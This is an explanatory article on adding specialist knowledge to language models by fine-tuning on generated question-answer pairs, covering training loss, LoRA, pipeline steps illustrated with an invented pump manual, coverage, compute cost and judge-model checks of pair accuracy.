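# Adding specialist knowledge to a language model with generated question-answer pairs: methods, effects and tests

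## What it means to train knowledge into a model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. It can answer questions about subjects that its training text covered well, but it has little information about others, such as a company's internal procedures, a ruling from last month or the manual of an uncommon machine. Methods of supplying the missing knowledge are called knowledge injection, and one of them is further training on question-answer pairs. A second language model, the generator, receives the specialist documents one passage at a time and writes questions and answers about them. Engineers then train the first model to give those answers without being shown the documents. People who build such systems have disagreed for years about whether this training adds dependable facts to a model or mostly changes how the model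 phrases the knowledge it already had.

### Parameters and pretraining

A model's parameters are the numbers it uses to calculate a prediction from an input text. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026), a comparison of 23 models, includes a family of openly available models in six sizes, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. The family's developers trained it on a corpus of 18 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words).

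Most of that training is pretraining. The model works through the corpus and, at every position, assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge*, write the quantity to minimise, the loss, in the standard form:

L = −Σ log p(token | earlier tokens)

The loss is high when the model gives low probability to the tokens that followed in the text. The training software works out how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss, moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this with the next batch of text.

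A model learns facts as a by-product of learning to predict text. Parameters that favour "Canberra" after "The capital of Australia is" predict the corpus better than parameters that favour "Sydney", so training moves towards them. Nobody can read the facts out of the parameters as they would from a table, so finding out which facts a model has learned means asking it questions. The cleanest test is a closed-book question, which the model must answer from its parameters with no document supplied. *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters* (2020) introduced the term to distinguish such questions from earlier tests, which gave the model an article containing the answer or let it search for one. Larger models tend to do better on closed-book questions. *NanoKnow* (2026) found this across several sizes of one small model, and every size improved a good deal when the prompt included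 a passage with the answer.

The same mechanism produces hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or unsupported. A model asked about a machine absent from its training text still assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, and a plausible-looking figure may well be the most probable continuation. The model will decline to answer only if training has made "I don't know" more probable.

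### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains a finished model further on examples of inputs with the desired outputs. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide for the company's customers, recommends starting with 50 well-crafted examples, a sensible number for teaching a format. Teaching the contents of documents takes far more examples. In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) generated 20 questions for every chunk of text.

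When the examples are question-answer pairs, the loss is the one that Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *KnowTuning*, set out:

L = −Σ log p(answer token | question, earlier answer tokens)

For each token in the desired answer, the model gives the correct token a probability based on the question and the answer tokens before it. The score is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, with the sign reversed. It is zero if the model gives every correct token a probability of 1, and it rises steeply as the correct tokens become less probable.

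For example, a question about the Tarn P4, a pump invented for illustration, might have an answer three tokens long. Before training, the model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss is the sum of their negative natural logarithms, 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11, or about 1.02. If training raises the probabilities to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99, the loss falls to about 0.17. The question's tokens serve as context but don't count towards the loss, so the model isn't trained to predict them.

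The formula doesn't measure whether an answer is true. If the generator copied a figure wrongly from the manual, training will raise the probability of the wrong figure just as it would the right one. The formula also covers only the wording in the pair, so a model with a low loss can still fail when a user words the question differently or needs the fact for a calculation.

Fine-tuning can change all of a model's parameters, but a common technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation) trains far fewer. It leaves the original parameters fixed and adds an update to each of several selected matrices in the model. Each update is the product of two thin matrices, and training changes only these thin matrices. A full update to a square matrix with 4,096 rows would contain about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, the setting that Yang and colleagues used, the two thin matrices contain 131,072, less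 than one per cent of that. The finished update is a small file, and an operator can store several for use with one base model.

### Three routes to specialist knowledge

Continued pretraining is one of two alternatives to fine-tuning on pairs. It applies the pretraining loss to the specialist documents themselves, or to rewrites of them, so every token of the text counts towards the loss and nobody has to write questions. The two methods now overlap in practice. *FineInstructions* (2026) converted ordinary pretraining documents into more than a billion instruction-answer pairs, so that models can train on worked examples at the scale of pretraining.

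Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation or RAG, does not change the model's parameters. OpenAI's *Question answering using embeddings-based search* (2022) describes a simple version. An operator splits the documents into short sections and computes an embedding for each, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning close together. When a question arrives, the software computes its embedding, ranks the sections by how close they are to the question, and puts the closest ones before the question in the prompt so the model can use them in its answer.

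Retrieval makes knowledge easier to update and check than training it into the model's parameters does. When the manufacturer revises the manual, the operator replaces a file instead of training the model again, and a user can check the answer against the retrieved passage.

Speed is one reason. A search step adds delay and another system to maintain. Xu, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *RING*, trained a model to recall passages from its own parameters before answering, and measured it at 3 to 19 times faster than retrieval. Prompt length is another. As Rakotonirina and colleagues point out, a model with documents in its prompt has to process them again for every query. The fictional patient records in one of their tests average 11,700 tokens each, so a thousand questions about one record mean nearly 12 million tokens of repeated reading, where the questions alone might come to a few tens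 of thousands. (Saving the model's intermediate calculations for a document and reusing them avoids much of this, and their study covers that option as well.)

Another reason for training knowledge into a model is offline use, for instance on a ship or in a plant whose network has no outside connection. This seems a weaker reason, since the machine running the model can also store a modest document index. It is stronger when the machine lacks the memory or computing power for long prompts.

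Retrieval can also fall short when an answer is scattered over many documents, because the system passes only a few sections to the model. Yang and colleagues kept the best four of twenty candidates. That is enough to look up one service interval, but probably not to find which of two hundred machines share a fault. *From Memorization to Absorption* (2026) argues that retrieved facts stay outside the parameters, so the model cannot combine them with the rest of its knowledge as it combines what it learned in training. It adds that a model that decides for itself when to search may not do so if it knows just enough to give a confident wrong answer. These are real weaknesses of retrieval, but they do not establish that trained facts combine any better, and some of the evidence on reasoning with trained facts is discouraging.

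At least one large firm has made the investment. Thomson Reuters (2026) announced in August that it had spent $40 million turning an open-source model into its own, called Thomson, with training on content from its legal, tax and news services. *How we built Thomson* (Kardos-Nyheim, 2026) explains that this training was continued pretraining and has so far used less than ten per cent of the company's material. In the company's published research test, the model still used its legal databases.

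Smaller organisations now have fewer places to train knowledge into a model. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations* page, the company closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Models with downloadable parameters are the obvious alternative.

### Style or facts

The usual advice is against using fine-tuning to add knowledge. OpenAI published a widely repeated version of this advice on a web page, which describes fine-tuning as "better suited to teaching specialized tasks or styles" and less reliable for recalling facts. The page compares fine-tuning to studying for an exam a week away, by which time the student may forget or misremember details, and compares putting text in the prompt to taking the exam with open notes. Willison, who quoted the passage on his blog, credits it to Ted Sanders of OpenAI.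 The company has since archived the page with a warning that it may be out of date. An undated practitioner's column, *When to fine tune and when not to*, gives similar advice because retrieval is, in its view, a much simpler way to get a model to handle a new body of knowledge.

*LIMA* (2023) seemed to give the advice a theoretical basis. It proposed the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining, and that later training for conversation teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of examples should be enough to teach the format, and the researchers used just 1,000 prompts and responses. But the hypothesis describes what such training ordinarily does. A thousand varied examples of helpful conversation add few facts, but that is weak evidence about what a model would learn from fifty thousand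 question-answer pairs written from one set of manuals.

*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx, 2024) soon criticised the hypothesis as "at best, an over-simplification", partly because suitable later training made models much better at absorbing new knowledge and using it to answer multi-step questions. The dispute has been hard to settle because its terms are vague. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) observes that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, that supporters were arguing from quite different kinds of evidence, and that critics had used the same vagueness.

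Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab's experiment in *From Style to Facts* (2025) challenges the practical advice most directly. They began by reproducing the contrast the advice draws between learning style and learning facts, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. For style, they rewrote chatbot replies in ten tones, from formal to sycophantic, and fine-tuned a separate model on each tone. An evaluator matched responses to tones with 96.3% accuracy. For facts, they fine-tuned the same model on the full text of 259 Wikipedia articles about weather and sport in 2024, events later than its original training data, and asked it exam-style questions. It answered 11% correctly.

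Both tests used a judge model, a language model that marks answers by comparing them with a reference or a set of criteria. Judge models make it practical to mark thousands of free-text answers, but they make mistakes, so careful researchers check a sample by hand. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) included such a check.

Zhao and colleagues argue that the gap between 96.3% and 11% does not prove that fine-tuning teaches style and not facts, because the two tests differ in too many other ways. A choice among ten tones contains very little information, while the articles contain hundreds of separate facts, many of them numbers. The tone models were trained and tested on conversations, but the other models were trained on long articles and tested with questions. The researchers therefore ran nearly 4,000 further fine-tuning experiments that varied these factors.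 It made little difference whether the information was about the outside world or a character for the model to adopt. The form of the training text mattered a great deal, with question-answer pairs among the best forms and encyclopedia-style articles among the worst. Numbers were harder to teach than categories.

This undermines the explanation for the low score, but it does not make fine-tuning reliable for facts. The models remained poor at multi-step reasoning with what they had learned, even where they could state it when asked directly, and the datasets were small, at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 tokens. If the low score comes largely from the form and amount of the training material, engineers can improve it by changing that material, and later work suggests that this is possible. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) beat retrieval in five of six settings with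 a mixture of question-answer pairs and generated documents, though Rakotonirina and colleagues still got their best average accuracy with the document in the prompt. The old advice is more accurate as a warning about typical results than as a statement of what fine-tuning can do.

Deciding whether to train on pairs involves three questions more specific than whether training teaches style or facts. The first is whether the pairs are true. The training loss does not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, so somebody has to check them before training starts, ideally one atomic fact (a single statement that can be true or false by itself) at a time. The second is whether the model absorbs the facts, so that it can use them in wordings and tasks that were not in the pairs. Only closed-book questions unlike the training examples can show this. The third is what else changes in the model.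 Fine-tuning adjusts parameters that the model also uses for everything it could do before, so it might recite every fact about the pump correctly but become less trustworthy about everything else. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) treats the false statements that can follow fine-tuning as a kind of forgetting.

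## How the question-answer pairs are written

In the full pipeline, engineers split the documents into passages, and the generator lists the atomic facts in each one. The generator then writes questions and answers about those facts, includes the names that link them to their source, and writes reworded versions. Finally, software removes duplicates. Published pipelines often skip a step or combine several in one prompt.

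The running example is an invented page from the manual of the Tarn P4, the fictional pump from the loss calculation above. The whole page is 28 words long:

> Tarn P4 coolant pump: maintenance. Replace the seal every 1,800 operating hours. The maximum inlet pressure is 6 bar. The seal is fluorocarbon, because the coolant attacks rubber.

### From documents to atomic facts

Researchers have used source passages of very different lengths. In *Systematic Knowledge Injection into Large Language Models via Diverse Augmentation*, Bhushan, Nandwani and colleagues (2025) used two IBM technical manuals and split any chapter longer than 8,000 tokens into pieces of 4,000. In *Synthetic Knowledge Ingestion*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2024) had the generator write pairs about one, two or three sentences at a time, with the rest of the text in its prompt for context. In *Injecting New Knowledge into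 Large Language Models via Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Mecklenburg, Lin and colleagues (2024) used the existing sections of Wikipedia articles but dropped those that were almost entirely tables. Dropping such sections would be a poor choice for a pump manual, where the tables may well hold the pressures and service intervals.

The Tarn P4 page fits into one passage, but splitting it just before "Replace the seal" would leave a second passage that doesn't show which pump the instruction is for.

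To get atomic facts, Mecklenburg and colleagues told GPT-4 to break each section into the simplest possible statements, split compound sentences, and use full names instead of pronouns. *Data Doping or True Intelligence?* (Jan, Ali and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same process for text about seven events of 2024, which yielded 126 facts that the researchers all checked by hand. Checking is worthwhile because lists like these are uneven. Mecklenburg and colleagues' published sample includes "Westwood One is a company", which hardly needs teaching, and "Viktor Hovland had no bogeys in his round", which doesn't identify the tournament or the round.

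The Tarn P4 page yields four facts:

1. The Tarn P4's seal needs replacing every 1,800 operating hours.
2. The Tarn P4's maximum inlet pressure is 6 bar.
3. The Tarn P4's seal is fluorocarbon.
4. The Tarn P4 has a fluorocarbon seal because its coolant attacks rubber.

The last fact breaks the rule about splitting compound sentences because splitting it would separate "the coolant attacks rubber" from the choice of seal. A mechanic thinking of fitting a cheap rubber seal needs that connection. Conditions and exceptions ("unless the pump runs above 80 °C") also need to stay with the facts they qualify.

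Some facts aren't worth turning into question-answer pairs. Mecklenburg and colleagues let GPT-4 skip facts that were too broad or had little to do with the document, then reviewed the skipped facts by hand. They agreed with skipping a remark about Russia's losses in fighting Nazism, which came from an article on the 2018 football World Cup. They restored a fact about religious leaders petitioning the head of the National Football League, because the petition was about moving the Super Bowl, the subject of the article.

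### Questions and answers that stand alone

A user who asks the finished model about a pump won't supply the page from the manual, so each training question has to make sense without it. Bhushan and colleagues told their generator to avoid pronouns, never to mention "the document", and to use the document's title where a question needed context. Some questions still contained phrases such as "in the above passage", so they used a second prompt to screen the test questions, which removed 90 of 515 for one manual and 863 of 3,132 for the other. They describe this screening only for the test questions, so the training pairs, which came from the same generator and prompt, probably kept similar faults.

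Screening for phrases also misses less obvious cases. "What is the maximum inlet pressure?" would pass the screen because it doesn't mention a passage, but it is unclear without the name of the pump. More capable generators have had the same problem. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) tried using OpenAI's reasoning models to write test questions. The models often wrote questions that gave away the answer, or that made no sense without the source text even when told to avoid this.

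The following pairs, all invented, show some common faults.

| Fact | Good pair | Bad pair | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal interval | How often does the seal on a Tarn P4 pump need replacing? Every 1,800 operating hours. | How often should it be replaced? Every 1,800 hours. | "It" could be any part of any machine, and without "operating" the answer could mean hours by the clock. |
| Inlet pressure | What is the maximum inlet pressure of the Tarn P4? 6 bar. | According to the page above, what is the maximum pressure? 6 bar. | The user has no page above, and the limit applies only to the inlet. |
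| Seal material | What material is the Tarn P4's seal? Fluorocarbon. | Does the Tarn P4's fluorocarbon seal contain fluorocarbon? Yes. | The question contains the answer, so the model has to learn only "yes". |
| Reason | Why does the Tarn P4 have a fluorocarbon seal? Its coolant attacks rubber. | Why does the Tarn P4 have a fluorocarbon seal? Fluorocarbon withstands higher temperatures. | The answer is plausible, but the page gives a different reason. |

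The bad answer about temperature is the hardest to catch by reading the pair alone, which is one reason to check pairs against their source passages before training.

Answers vary in length from a single figure to a paragraph. Han and colleagues, whose mixture of pairs and documents beat retrieval in most of their tests, write theirs in two steps. The generator first produces simple pairs from an article. A language model then answers each question again with a short explanation, and the new answer replaces the original. For the Tarn P4, an explained answer might be "A rubber seal is unsuitable for the Tarn P4, because the pump's coolant attacks rubber. The manual specifies fluorocarbon." If the passage contains no explanation, the generator may invent one. For example, the page gives no reason for the 6 bar limit, and a generator told to explain it may well attribute it to the strength of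 the housing.

Zhang and colleagues instead have the generator write the question and answer together, which they call interleaved generation, to keep them matched to each other and to the same source sentence. It doesn't always work. In one of their published examples, the question is where the composer Vivaldi was born and the answer, Venice, is correct, but the source sentence attached to the pair is about *The Four Seasons* and doesn't support the answer.

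### Names, rewording and duplicates

A model trained on two hundred pump manuals has to connect each figure with the right pump. In preliminary experiments, Han and colleagues found that accuracy was lower when the training text left out details such as the company's name or a story's title and author. For the Tarn P4, the simplest precaution is to put the pump's full name in every question and most answers. If the manufacturer has changed the interval from one edition of the manual to the next, the edition should be included too.

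Bhushan and colleagues' method, PA-RAG, puts a more general label, a domain marker, before every question, both in training and in use. For the IBM manuals it was "This query is with reference to IBM Redbooks". The marker is meant to help the model separate the new material from its other knowledge. In their tests it made little difference. Removing it lowered recall, the share of the words in the reference answer that also appeared in the model's answer, from 77.6% to 76.5%. Without the marker, one judge model scored the answers slightly lower and another scored them slightly higher. A marker shared by a whole collection also doesn't distinguish the Tarn P4 from other pumps in the range, so it can only supplement the product's name.

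Rewording a question gives the model several ways to reach the same fact. Mecklenburg and colleagues asked for ten pairs per fact and suggested that the generator begin with direct questions and then paraphrase them. But a set of only paraphrases can be monotonous. For example, ten paraphrased questions about the Tarn P4's seal interval all have the same number as their answer. A more useful set might include a question that uses the interval, such as "A Tarn P4 has run 1,500 operating hours since its last seal change. How many remain before the next?", with the answer 300.

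Educational schemes can provide such variety systematically. Xu, Samia and Liu (2026), in *DS²-Instruct*, spread their questions over the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which run from remembering through applying and analysing to creating. Their method uses no specialist documents. The generator expands a list of keywords about a field, with some help from a general collection of texts, and writes questions about single keywords and pairs of keywords. The software keeps a question only if the generator gives the same answer often enough over repeated attempts. This may suit finance or medicine, where a large model can already answer many questions correctly. A generator could not supply the service interval of the Tarn P4 this way, but the six levels are just as usable when the manual is in its prompt.

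A simple way to remove duplicates is to reject any new pair that is already in the collection, as Mecklenburg and colleagues did. Exact matching keeps useful paraphrases, but it also keeps questions that differ only by a comma, as in "1,800" and "1800". Comparing embeddings would catch these near-copies, but a similarity threshold set too low would also remove the paraphrases that the previous step was supposed to add.

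### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a document's facts that appear in at least one pair. A generator prompted only to write questions about a passage tends to cover the prominent facts repeatedly and may miss the rest entirely.

In early 2024, Mecklenburg and colleagues compared two ways of deciding how many pairs to write, using Wikipedia articles on six sporting events, five of them later than GPT-4's training data. In the token-based design, GPT-4 wrote pairs about a section until they contained ten times as many tokens as the section. In the fact-based design, it wrote ten pairs for every atomic fact. They also took subsets of each collection, at a tenth and half of its full size, and fine-tuned GPT-4 separately on each.

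They then used embedding similarity to count how many pairs in the token-based sets dealt with each fact. About 20% of the facts had no pair, even in the largest sets, while one fact in the article on the 2023 Women's World Cup had more than 25. The exact share depends on the similarity threshold for a match, but the coverage is too uneven to result from the threshold alone.

On the Tarn P4 page, the two designs might divide 40 pairs like this (the counts are invented):

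| Atomic fact | Pairs from a token budget | Pairs from a quota per fact |
|---|---|---|
| Seal interval | 22 | 10 |
| Inlet pressure | 0 | 10 |
| Seal material | 13 | 10 |
| Reason for the material | 5 | 10 |

Gaps left by a token budget can also go unnoticed if engineers write the test questions by the same method as the training pairs, because a fact missing from the training pairs, such as a pressure limit, is likely to be missing from the test too. Mecklenburg and colleagues gave models trained on medium-sized token-based sets a test that covered every listed fact. Accuracy was between 12.8% and 37.3% lower, in relative terms, than on the token-based test.

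It is harder to say how much better the model learned from the fact-based pairs, because those sets were larger, as the researchers acknowledge. The fact-based sets contained from about twice to 20 to 29 times as many tokens as the source articles, while the token-based sets contained from about the same number to about ten times as many. The researchers also checked whether the larger fact-based sets did better only because training on them took longer. Ten pairs per fact, with three passes through the data, beat five pairs per fact with six passes on all six articles, though on some by only 3 to 5%. Variety therefore seems to help at least a little beyond the effect of extra training.

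The better argument for a quota is that it ensures every listed fact gets its pairs. Newer generators may spread their questions more evenly than GPT-4 did, but a token budget doesn't ensure that they will. However, a quota covers only the facts on the list. If the generator misses the inlet pressure when it breaks the page into facts, no later step will add it.

Bhushan and colleagues measured coverage differently, as the share of a chapter's tokens that also appear in its pairs. Their first sets covered 84.4% of one manual and 82.5% of the other. Token coverage is easier to calculate than coverage of facts, but it can mislead. Suppose the only pair about pressure on the Tarn P4 page asks which unit the manual uses for the maximum inlet pressure, and the answer is "bar". The pairs could then contain 27 of the page's 28 words but omit the "6", which is the number an operator needs.

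### Variants of the pipeline

PA-RAG mainly adds several answers to each question. The generator receives the passage and the question again and writes as many correct answers as it can in different forms, such as a list, a sentence taken from the text or a summary. Bhushan and colleagues kept up to five answers per question, averaging 4.6. For the Tarn P4, ten questions about each of four facts would turn 28 words of text into about 184 pairs. Token coverage of the two manuals rose to 93.6% and 92.4%, because fuller answers include more of the surrounding text. This step adds no new questions, so a fact that no question covers appears only in passing, in an answer about something else.

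Using several answers per question made far more difference than the domain marker. Without them, recall on the first manual fell from 77.6% to 72.0%, and the share of answers that one judge model accepted fell from 95.3% to 84.9%. The model also received five retrieved passages with each test question, so these were not closed-book tests. But recall fell more, from 73.4% to 65.8%, on questions where the search found nothing from the right chapter and the model had to rely on its parameters.

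Zhang and colleagues repeat material by writing pairs from overlapping passages. Their assembled sets combine pairs written from one, two and three sentences at a time, so the same sentence contributes to several pairs with different amounts of context. In fine-tuning, they tested the three lengths separately, and single sentences did best by a small margin. They tested the assembled pairs in continued pretraining of Llama 2, a model from 2023. Compared with pairs from single sentences alone, the assembled pairs gave slightly higher scores on two sets of questions and a lower score on the third, so more pairs from the same text don't always help.

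A model can also write the pairs for its own training. Park and colleagues did this with 75 invented news items, one of which defines a new arithmetical operation. The model wrote questions about each item, then answered them in a separate conversation with the item in its prompt. The researchers then fine-tuned the same model on the questions and answers without the item, using 1,024 generated conversations per item. For mathematics and coding, the larger models came close to the accuracy they had with the news in the prompt. This method needs no second model, and the answers are already in the model's own style. But if the model misunderstands an item, it trains on its own mistake.

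Leaving the item out of the training prompt is very important. When Park and colleagues put the news before each pair during training, the models learned almost nothing, an effect they call contextual shadowing. They explain this effect in terms of the loss. Suppose a model with the Tarn P4 page in its prompt gives the token "6" a probability of 0.99. The loss on that token is about 0.01, so training barely changes the parameters. Without the page, the probability might be 0.05 and the loss about 3, so training changes the parameters much more.

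PA-RAG puts passages in the training prompts because Bhushan and colleagues want a model that works with retrieval. In some prompts a passage contains the answer, and in others all the passages are irrelevant. Each question has several answers, so it usually appears in both kinds of prompt. For two chapters, the researchers also tried training with only the first kind. When retrieval later failed on questions from those chapters, recall was 68.1%, compared with 75.0% after training with both kinds. Park and colleagues found a similar but much larger loss. For a closed-book model of the Tarn P4 manual, the source page should be in the generator's prompt but not in the training pairs.

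PA-RAG also uses self-written answers to preserve the model's existing abilities. Before fine-tuning, the model answers varied general prompts on subjects such as coding, mathematics and writing. PA-RAG adds these replay pairs to the training pairs from the manuals. Without them, the model's average score on general benchmarks was 1.9 points lower. *MixSD* (2026) applies a related idea to the new facts. It builds each training answer one token at a time from the model's own predictions, some of them made with the correct answer in the prompt. These answers tend to state the right fact in wording that is already probable under the model, which is intended to make learning them disturb its other abilities less.

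### What the pairs cost to produce

Han and colleagues give a rough formula for the computation needed to generate synthetic text and train on it:

C ≈ 2MD + 6ND

C is the number of arithmetic operations, M the number of parameters in the generator, N the number of parameters in the trained model, and D the number of synthetic tokens. A model uses about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to process one token, so generating the data takes about 2MD operations. Training also requires calculating how each parameter affects the loss, which adds about four operations per parameter for each token and brings the training total to about 6ND.

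Their most expensive run used a generator with 70 billion parameters, a trained model with 8 billion and 700 million synthetic tokens:

- generation: 2 × (70 × 10⁹) × (700 × 10⁶) = 9.8 × 10¹⁹ operations
- training: 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (700 × 10⁶) ≈ 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations

The total is about 1.3 × 10²⁰, and generating the text accounts for three quarters of it. By this formula, generation takes more compute than training whenever the generator is more than three times the size of the trained model. If a model writes its own pairs, generation accounts for a quarter of the total.

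The researchers convert the total into 18.5 hours on one H100, a processor widely used for AI. This assumes that the chip performs 1,979 trillion operations per second throughout, with no other overhead. At 40% of that speed, the work would take about 46 hours. The formula also counts only one pass through the synthetic text, while the runs made two and mixed in 10% ordinary web text. It omits the generator's input tokens as well. The stories in the main test averaged 6,000 tokens, so if the generator receives a whole story for every batch of questions, its input may be longer than its output.

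Even so, computation is unlikely to be the obstacle for a small collection. If the Tarn P4 manual had 50,000 tokens and the engineers generated a hundred times as many, the formula would give a training time of about eight minutes at peak speed. Bhushan and colleagues' training times are a more realistic guide. They made 18,986 training pairs from a 76-page manual and 126,213 from a 158-page one. Using LoRA on four A100 processors, which are older than the H100, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters in under 5 hours for the first manual and under 15 for the second, not counting the time to write the pairs.

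## Checking the pairs before training

Engineers need to remove false pairs before training. Generators make several kinds of mistake, and no single check finds them all. The examples below are invented and use the Tarn P4 page from the previous section.

| Fault | Faulty pair | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer not in the passage | Who may replace the seal on a Tarn P4? A certified technician. | The page doesn't mention who does the work. |
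| Altered number | How often does the seal on a Tarn P4 need replacing? Every 1,080 operating hours. | The page gives 1,800. |
| Dropped condition | What is the maximum pressure of the Tarn P4? 6 bar. | The limit applies only to the inlet. |
| Question ambiguous without its passage | What material is the seal? Fluorocarbon. | The question could be about any machine. |
| Answer from the generator's memory | What temperature can the Tarn P4's seal withstand? About 200 °C. | The figure is typical of fluorocarbon seals, but the page gives no temperature. |
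| Source wrong or out of date | How often does the seal on a Tarn P4 need replacing? Every 1,800 operating hours. | The pair matches the page, but the manufacturer has since shortened the interval to 1,500. |

The page supports neither the technician nor the 200 °C. The temperature may well be correct, though, so a reviewer who knows about seals could easily let it through. *ErrEval* (2026) has a similar list for generated questions, including vague wording, information that the passage doesn't mention and answers that miss the question.

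### How often generated pairs are wrong

Published error rates range from about 5% to 40%, though researchers counted different things. At the low end, three annotators for *LiveCLKTBench* (2025) checked a sample of generated pairs against their sources. They left out the few they disagreed about and found 95.2% of the rest valid. The source didn't confirm the answer in 3.6% of pairs and contradicted it in 1.2%.

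In *BharatSynthQA*, Naik, Sharma and Agarwal (2026) got worse results with pairs that Llama 4 Scout generated from Wikipedia articles about Indian temples. Three people each rated the same 200 pairs and judged the answer fully correct in 61% of ratings, partly correct in 23% and incorrect in 16%.

The highest error rate comes from a project that gave its generator no source passages. Hosen (2025), in *Fine-Tuning a 7B Advisor on Free-Tier GPUs*, used Gemini 1.0 Pro, a comparatively weak model, to write conversations advising students who want to study abroad. A judge model checked 40 of the answers, with outside sources used to settle each disputed claim. Eleven contained a clear falsehood, or 16 if less certain errors are counted. The fine-tuned model later made the same kinds of error.

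Putting the source in the prompt helps, but even the newest models add unsupported claims. According to *GauntletScore* (2026), models from four leading developers had hallucination rates of 6.5% to 19.2% on a summarisation leaderboard in October 2026. A summary contains more statements than a short answer, so these figures probably overstate the risk for a single pair.

Some developers rely on a judge model to measure the error rate. *K2-V2* (2025) used one to check pairs from 8,000 documents. The judge rated over 95% of the pairs as supported, although a small model, Mistral 7B, had written them. The true rate may be that high, but the judge's mistakes also affect the figure.

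### Testing whether the passage supports the answer

The most direct check is to give a judge model the passage and the pair and ask whether the passage supports the answer. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026) used GPT-6 Astra for one such check and includes the instructions. The model must ignore outside knowledge and reject a claim if any important part is missing from the evidence, if a number, date or name is wrong, if the scope is too broad, or if the claim adds a cause or detail that isn't in the evidence.

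Those instructions cover the invented technician, the altered interval, the missing "inlet" and the remembered temperature. Catching the ambiguity in "What material is the seal?" takes a separate check in which the judge sees only the question, because a judge that also has the page can tell which seal is meant.

Judges miss many unsupported answers and wrongly flag supported ones. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, look for unsupported answers in three collections that people had already labelled. It found 82%, 86% and 66% of them, but only 60%, 48% and 65% of the answers it flagged were unsupported. It did worse when the passage was longer than 5,000 characters, which is a reason to check each pair against a short passage rather than a whole chapter.

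Results can be far worse on harder material. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about faulty programs written by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but less than 25% of the invalid feedback. They would probably do better on pairs about a pump, because checking a figure against a 28-word page is much easier than working out what a program does.

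*RARE* (2026) checked two model-run filters by hand, one for pieces of information from documents and one for the logic of questions, using 120 accepted and 120 rejected items for each. In these samples, the first filter had accepted 8 faulty items and the second 12. Nearly half of the rejected items were sound. The researchers accepted that loss because they considered a flawed question worse than a missing one. The same reasoning suits training pairs, which are easy to replace.

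A judge can agree with people overall and still miss flawed pairs. Naik and colleagues chose their judge partly because it agreed with human ratings 91% of the time, in a trial of only 20 pairs. It then kept 98,677 of 131,494 pairs (75%), but the human raters had given full marks in only 61% of their ratings. If the raters' sample was typical, at least 18% of the pairs the judge kept would fall short of full marks, even if it kept every good one.

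Dropped conditions are especially hard to catch. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) planted errors in lists of acceptable answers and asked models to review them. The models detected additions six to seven times as often as omissions. A reviewer can see an extra item on the page, but has to work out what should be there to notice a missing one. A pair that leaves out "inlet" poses much the same problem.

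The wording of the prompt makes a large difference here. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which tested models on flawed chains of reasoning, the models found 31% of omissions with a general prompt and 79% with one that listed the types of error. With either prompt, they wrongly flagged 20% of the sound chains. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they found 90% but wrongly flagged half of the sound chains. For the Tarn P4, it seems worth asking the judge directly whether the page limits the answer in a way that the pair does not mention.

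### Answering the question again

Another check is to have a model answer the question from the passage and compare its answer with the one in the pair. *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method with three small models. One picked a short answer from a passage, another wrote a question for it, and a third answered the question from the passage. The researchers kept the pair only if the two answers matched. For the Tarn P4, this check would reject a pair giving 1,080 hours if the third model answered 1,800.

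Alberti and colleagues ran two versions of the pipeline on 8 million passages, and 2.4 million pairs survived the screen in one and 3.2 million in the other. In a check by hand, 39% of 46 surviving pairs were correct, compared with 16% of 44 discarded ones. These proportions suggest that the screen discarded roughly 40% to 50% of all correct pairs, though the samples are small. Models trained on the surviving pairs still did better than models trained without the screen.

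*Training Question Answering Models From Synthetic Data* (2020) also found that the method discards questions with good answers. Its remedy was to write two questions for each answer and test them separately, so that one bad question doesn't remove the fact from the training set.

A larger model can do every step itself. In *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023), GPT-4 wrote the pairs and then answered its own questions from the passage. This check can miss errors because a model may misread a passage the same way twice. Questions that are ambiguous without the passage also pass, because the model sees the passage when it answers. Comparing the answers also takes care, since an exact match would reject "6 bar" against "a maximum of 6 bar", while a loose one would accept "1,800 hours" for "1,800 operating hours".

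Using a different generator for the second answer removes some shared mistakes, but not all. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. If the models had chosen randomly among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. They agreed substantially more often, especially if they came from the same developer or were both accurate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

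A misconception about the law that models share should matter less when the prompt includes the relevant text. But a badly scanned table could mislead every model that reads it. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that dependence between judges' errors matters more than the number of judges.

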